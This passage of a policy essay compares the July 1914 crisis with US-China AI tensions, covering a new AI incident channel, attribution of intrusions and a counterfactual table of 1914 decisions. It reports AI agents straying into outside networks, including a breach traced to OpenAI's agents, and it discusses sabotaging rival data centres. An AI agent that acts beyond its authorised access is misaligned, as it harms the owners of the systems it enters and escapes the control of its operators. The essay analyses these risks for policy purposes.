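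This could lead both governments to misread an accident. American officials who know about the intelligence law may assume that an intrusion by a Chinese company's agent had official approval. Chinese officials who know what would happen to a domestic company that defied them may doubt that an American company acted without Washington's knowledge. Legally, both would be wrong to hold the other state responsible on this basis alone, since a state is not responsible for a company's actions merely because it could have stopped them.

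### The incident channel

At Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI risks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement calls it the AI Dialogue. The sentences quoted from the two announcements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't specify what would count as an incident or how quickly either government would report one.

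In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

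According to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the more basic problem is that neither government reliably hears about incidents itself. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling regulators about them. The main federal office for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

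Some American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report incidents. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report the most serious ones, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In 1914, Britain entered the war 12 days after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia.

Rival states have agreed before to warn each other about their own accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months of the explosion, states agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. Other countries' instruments can detect radiation even if no one reports it, but nothing comparable revealed the Medicare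 intrusion.

### The same intrusion during a crisis

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The Medicare case suggests one. Suppose China is blockading Taiwan and American warships are approaching. Chinese technicians find an intruder in the network that schedules their navy's fuel and ammunition, and trace it to rented servers in the United States. The intruder is an American developer's AI agent that strayed in while answering a test question about shipping. Beijing demands an explanation within 48 hours.

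Washington would first have to find out whose agent it was. A specific complaint makes this much faster than the review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI established that its own agents had probably caused it, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. But Hugging Face wanted help, whereas the Chinese navy would hesitate to give American investigators a detailed description of its network during a confrontation. Without those details, several companies would have to search enormous records for an incident they knew little about. The American government might have only a company's preliminary guess when the 48 hours ran out.

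Next it would have to show what the agent had been told to do. The company's logs should record this, but outsiders have had trouble getting such logs even in calmer times. According to a letter published by US Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI had not released the logs lawmakers had requested about the Hugging Face attack. Fortune reported that OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review, which covered roughly one week and left out a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems. Chinese investigators would have more reason than Congress to suspect that someone had edited the logs.

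The US government would find it hardest to prove that no American official had ordered the intrusion. A log of the company's instructions cannot rule out separate instructions from someone in government. American intelligence agencies probably have intruders of their own in Chinese military networks, as China does in American infrastructure, so Washington could not give Chinese investigators free access to its intelligence.

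A denial would do little to change Chinese leaders' minds. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Suppose also that a guilty government would deny it 95 per cent as often as an innocent one. After a denial, Chinese leaders should still put the chance at about 79 per cent. If Washington instead did something that a guilty government would do only a tenth as often as an innocent one, they should lower their estimate to about 29 per cent.

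Reporting the intrusion before China discovered it would be an action of this kind, since spies rarely report their own intrusions. It is also the best argument for the incident channel, provided that companies find their agents' intrusions within hours and tell the government at once. Once China had complained, Washington could still get the company to suspend all its agents. Customers around the world would notice the suspension, and it would be expensive for the company. It would show that Washington took the complaint seriously, but not prove that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

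Wiesner had better evidence than Chinese investigators would have. The suspects were in prison and talking, but it still took him until 15 days after the murder to report. His finding favoured the Serbian government on the main point, but it made no difference because Vienna had already decided. Good evidence could help only if the leaders in Beijing were still undecided.

Each accident a company admits also makes the next innocent explanation easier to believe and gives guilty governments a better excuse. A state whose hackers lose access to a rival's network can now blame a company's out-of-control agent. Washington might find that claim hard to disprove, and Beijing would find it equally hard to believe.

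## Four decisions of 1914 under present conditions

Whether Beijing believed such an excuse would depend on how long its leaders had to decide, what advice they got from AI systems and how much they feared an American lead. These factors affect one another, so a list of differences between 1914 and today cannot show their combined effect. Lebow (2009) recommends counterfactuals ("what if" questions about the past) for such problems because they let historians trace interacting causes.

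Suppose that in July 1914 Germany and Russia are AI-armed great powers. Both have satellites, fast missiles, nuclear weapons on submarines and AI advisers trained on much the same texts. Germany's client state, Austria-Hungary, and Russia's ally, France, have no nuclear weapons. The leading frontier AI developer is a Russian company, and Berlin expects the company's models to give Russia a military lead by 1917. The leaders, their quarrels and the dates are unchanged.

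In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), the political scientist Jack Levy recommends that counterfactuals change as little of history as possible. A world in which Princip missed is a good counterfactual because he could easily have missed. Putting missile submarines in 1914 breaks Levy's rule. Philosophers call this a miracle counterfactual, because nothing could have brought it about. Levy thinks such counterfactuals are useful for working out what a theory implies, but they cannot show what Wilhelm would have done.

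The table gives a judgement of how each condition alone would affect each of the four decisions, and how all the conditions together would affect them.

| Condition | Germany's assurance | 48-hour ultimatum | Russian mobilisation | German attack in the west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Less likely | Less likely if Berlin hesitates | Less likely | Much less likely |
| Satellites | No change | Little change | Less likely | Less likely |
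| Faster messages and weapons | No change | Less useful | More likely, as missile dispersal | More likely, as a missile strike |
| Similar AI advisers | Depends on the question | Slightly more likely | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| An AI incident nobody ordered | Less likely | More likely | More likely | More likely, as sabotage |
| Fear of an AI lead | More likely | Little change | Slightly less likely | More likely, as sabotage |
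| All together | Less likely without conditions | About as likely if Germany's promise holds | Less likely, but missiles disperse | Invasion much less likely, sabotage more likely |

### Berlin's assurance, 5–6 July

When Wilhelm promised his support, he had seen a letter and a memorandum from Vienna but no list of demands on Serbia. He expected Russia to be hostile and accepted that it might fight. He and Bethmann Hollweg feared losing their ally, and feared Russia's growth even more. Almost every option was still open to them. Germany's ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, had been warning the Austrians against hasty steps, and Berlin could have let him continue. Instead, according to 1914-1918-online, Wilhelm wrote "Who authorized him to act that way?" on the ambassador's report, and the warnings stopped.

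Bethmann Hollweg thought Germany would gain whatever happened. If Russia fought, Germany would probably win. If Russia or France held back, Germany would have "the chance to break the Entente apart". Under present conditions, Germany could not win a war against a Russia whose nuclear weapons could destroy German cities. It could still hope to split the Entente, and its chances might even look better, because Berlin could reason that no Tsar would risk nuclear war for Serbia. Germany would therefore probably still back Austria-Hungary, but would want to read its demands on Serbia first.

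Fear of a rival's AI lead would have the opposite effect. If Germany's position was going to be much worse by 1917, a chance to split Russia from France in 1914 would be worth more.

AI advice could matter here because Wilhelm gave his answer on the day he was asked, before he had spoken to his chancellor. A model could have listed a dozen possible conditions within a minute. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models often attached conditions when the format allowed it. But if Wilhelm had asked only how to show loyalty to an ally, a model would probably have advised him on that instead of suggesting conditions.

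The kind of trigger matters too. Wilhelm had seen Franz Ferdinand a few weeks before the murder and grieved for him as a friend. Even a fatal accident caused by a company's software would be less likely to make a ruler promise war the same week.

### The ultimatum, 23–25 July

Austria-Hungary's ministers knew that the ultimatum would probably lead to war, since Berchtold had told Franz Joseph on 14 July that they must "reckon with the probability of war". They feared continued decline and a compromise arranged by the other powers. They could easily have given Serbia more time to reply. On 24 July Russia's ministers decided to ask Vienna for more time and to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, though they also sought the Tsar's permission to mobilise if necessary.

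Nuclear weapons would restrain Austria-Hungary mainly through their effect on Germany. If Germany put conditions on its support, Austria-Hungary would face Russia alone. If Germany's promise held, Austria-Hungary might feel safer than it did in 1914, because it could expect German nuclear weapons to keep Russia out.

Faster messages would spoil Berchtold's timing, since Poincaré could speak to the Tsar from his ship, and France and Russia could agree on an answer well within the ultimatum's 48 hours. AI would give some help to a government that wanted its ultimatum rejected. Vienna could test drafts on a copy of the model that Serbia's ministers used, to find demands that seemed moderate but that Serbia would still reject.

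Vienna would benefit most from an incident that no government ordered. Suppose the crisis starts with an AI agent rather than a murder. A Serbian firm rents the agent from the Russian developer, and it strays into Austria-Hungary's railway signalling and causes a collision that kills dozens of people. Vienna demands the agent's records and the names of those responsible. Serbia cannot hand over the records because they are on the developer's computers in St Petersburg. The developer may refuse to release them because they could reveal how its models work and who else uses them.

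Serbia had two days to reply to Austria-Hungary's ultimatum in 1914, but it could at least choose which demands to accept. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If an ultimatum today set the same deadline and its main demand were to trace a similar attack, a government that needed four days would fail to comply even if it wanted to, and a rival hoping for a refusal could treat that failure as one.

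### Russian mobilisation, 29–30 July

By 29 July Austria-Hungary was shelling Belgrade. The French and Russian general staffs knew the outline of Germany's plan to attack France first, and this knowledge strongly influenced what they did, according to Turner, a historian of the Russian mobilisation. Sazonov feared that Russia would go to war unprepared, while Nicholas feared being responsible for thousands of deaths. Nicholas could still wait. On the morning of 29 July he signed one decree for partial mobilisation and another for general mobilisation, which Sazonov could publish if Austria-Hungary did not stop, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. But the generals had no workable plan for partial mobilisation.

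With missile submarines, Russia's survival would not depend on how quickly its reservists reached the frontier. In 1914 the Russian government told only the representatives of friendly powers that general mobilisation had begun, according to *The First World War*. Satellites would make a general mobilisation impossible to hide today, but they would also help Nicholas prove that a smaller step really was small. Russia's original plan placed four armies against Austria-Hungary in Galicia and two others at Vilna and Warsaw. German analysts could check each day that the armies at Vilna and Warsaw had not gathered. Russia would also have a reason to avoid war until it gained its expected AI lead, although the prospect of a stronger army in 1917 did not stop it in 1914.

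The danger comes from combining satellites with fast weapons. Suppose Russia has 100 missile trucks in garrison and ten leave every hour. Germany can destroy nine in ten of the trucks that are still parked, but hardly any of the others. It would destroy 90 if it struck now, but only about 45 if it waited five hours. German commanders would see how fast the opportunity was shrinking, and Russian commanders would know this. If Russia found an unexplained intruder in its missile-warning network, it would have another reason to move its trucks, and Germany would see them move without knowing why.

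Whether similar AI advisers make war more or less likely depends on how many governments must be mistaken to start one. Suppose each government's adviser has a one in five chance of mistaking a precaution for preparations to attack. If the mistakes are independent, at least one government is misled in 36 per cent of crises and both are misled in 4 per cent. If both governments use the same model and it always makes the same mistake, both are misled in 20 per cent of crises, and never just one. Similar advisers are safer if one mistaken government is enough to start a war. If a calm government can usually restrain a mistaken one, as Wilhelm's telegram restrained Nicholas for a night, similar advisers are more dangerous because they mislead both governments five times as often.

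Similar advice could also suppress disagreement within a government. If Falkenhayn and Moltke had consulted the same model about whether Germany could safely wait, one of them might have given way sooner.

### Germany's ultimatum and attack, 31 July–4 August

Germany had allowed six weeks to beat France, and each day of Russian mobilisation left it a day less, as Sass explains in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* (2014). When Berlin confirmed Russia's general mobilisation on 31 July, German generals feared that delay would lose them the war. The government could still have stood on the defensive. Even on 4 August, Herwig points out, the German parliament could have refused to fund the war.

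Nuclear weapons make more difference to this decision than to any of the others. Germany wanted to beat France quickly so that it could send its army east to beat Russia. If conquering Russia could never be safe, beating France first would have little purpose, and attacking France might bring a nuclear reply from its ally. Satellites would also make the plan harder to carry out, because it depended on surprising the Belgians at Liège.

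The ultimatum would also change. A modern Germany might give Russia twelve hours to return its missile trucks to their bases. Russia could obey only by putting them back where Germany could destroy them, so it would probably refuse even if it did not intend to attack.

Germany would still fear the lead Russia would have by 1917, and with an invasion out of the question, its leaders might consider sabotaging Russia's AI data centres. In the bargaining example, where a state's chance of victory falls from 0.6 to 0.3, sabotage was worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war was below about 1 in 450. If German leaders think there is a three in four chance that Russia will blame a technical fault or a company's stray AI agent, they can accept a risk of about 1 in 110 that Russia will escalate once it identifies them, because they expect to be identified only one time in four.

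Russia might not see the sabotage as limited. If some of the affected data centres also processed satellite warnings, Russian officers would lose some of their ability to detect German missiles during the crisis. They might have a few hours to decide whether they were seeing an accident, an attempt to slow their AI programme or the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. The AI systems advising them would have been trained on decades of writing about surprise attacks. Russia's safest response would be to wait and rely on its submarines, but its generals would also have a reason to use their conventional missiles before losing them.

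### The chain as a whole

Some invented figures show how the changes combine. Suppose that in 1914 the assurance had a 70 per cent chance of following from the murder, and each later decision had the same chance of following from the one before. The chance of all four was then 24 per cent. Under present conditions, suppose the chances are 40 per cent for the assurance, 80 per cent each for the ultimatum and the Russian alert, and 5 per cent for a large attack. The chance of all four falls to about 1.3 per cent.

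But suppose also that in half of the crises that reach the last stage, the power that fears being overtaken chooses sabotage instead, and that one in ten of these cases leads to general war. This adds another 1.3 percentage points, so general war is as likely to start through sabotage as through a deliberate attack. The total, about 2.6 per cent, is roughly a ninth of the figure for 1914. If a nuclear war killed just over nine times as many people as the First World War, or nearly 190 million, the expected number of deaths would be the same as in 1914.

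The order of the decisions matters too. Halving the chance of an unconditional assurance halves the risks of both attack and sabotage, because neither happens without the earlier steps. Protecting data centres reduces only the risk of sabotage. If Germany had asked to see the ultimatum before promising anything, most of the questions about satellites, missile trucks and AI advisers might never have arisen.

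### Limits of the exercise

Real conditions do not change one at a time. Levy asks that the parts of an imagined world be consistent with one another, and the parts of the one imagined here are not entirely consistent. A Germany with missile submarines would hardly have planned to beat France in six weeks, and might have needed Austria-Hungary much less. Levy's example of such inconsistency is the economist Robert Fogel's estimate of how the United States would have developed without railways. Fogel assumed that cars would have replaced them, but the philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible.

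Smaller changes would be better evidence about 1914. Berlin could easily have let Tschirschky go on warning the Austrians, for instance. But such changes are not evidence about AI. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Levy quotes, thought this was a general problem with counterfactuals, because large ones change too much and small ones too little. Levy considers this too pessimistic, since a missed shot in Sarajevo would have been a small change with possibly enormous effects.

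Avoiding war in one crisis may also only delay it. Lebow argues that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Russia's growth would have forced Germany to replace its plan of attack with a more defensive one by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that Germany's leaders could have foreseen this too and would probably have gone to war first. He also recalls the 1965 attack on a base at Pleiku, in Vietnam, after which the United States escalated the war. The American official McGeorge Bundy said that Pleikus were like streetcars and another would soon come along. If a company managed to explain this incident in time, a government that feared a rival's AI lead might likewise use the next one as a reason for war.

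July 1914 is also only one case, and people study it because it ended in war. Levy concluded elsewhere that war was already likely when the archduke died and that leaders' room for manoeuvre shrank as the crisis went on. A pressure that mattered little in such a crisis might be decisive in a calmer one, or the reverse. The result also depends on which conditions the table includes, and it leaves out trade, public opinion and the legal power to start a war. France's constitution required both chambers of parliament to consent to a declaration of war, but Herwig notes that the government argued it needed no vote because Germany had attacked.

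Simulations could in principle add more cases. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), language models played the countries of the First World War, and the researchers replaced the assassination with milder or more serious incidents to see whether war still broke out. They also had to check whether the models were reasoning or just remembering, because the texts such models learn from contain many accounts of the real crisis. People have a similar difficulty. Levy cites evidence that those who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and that thinking through alternatives only partly corrects this.
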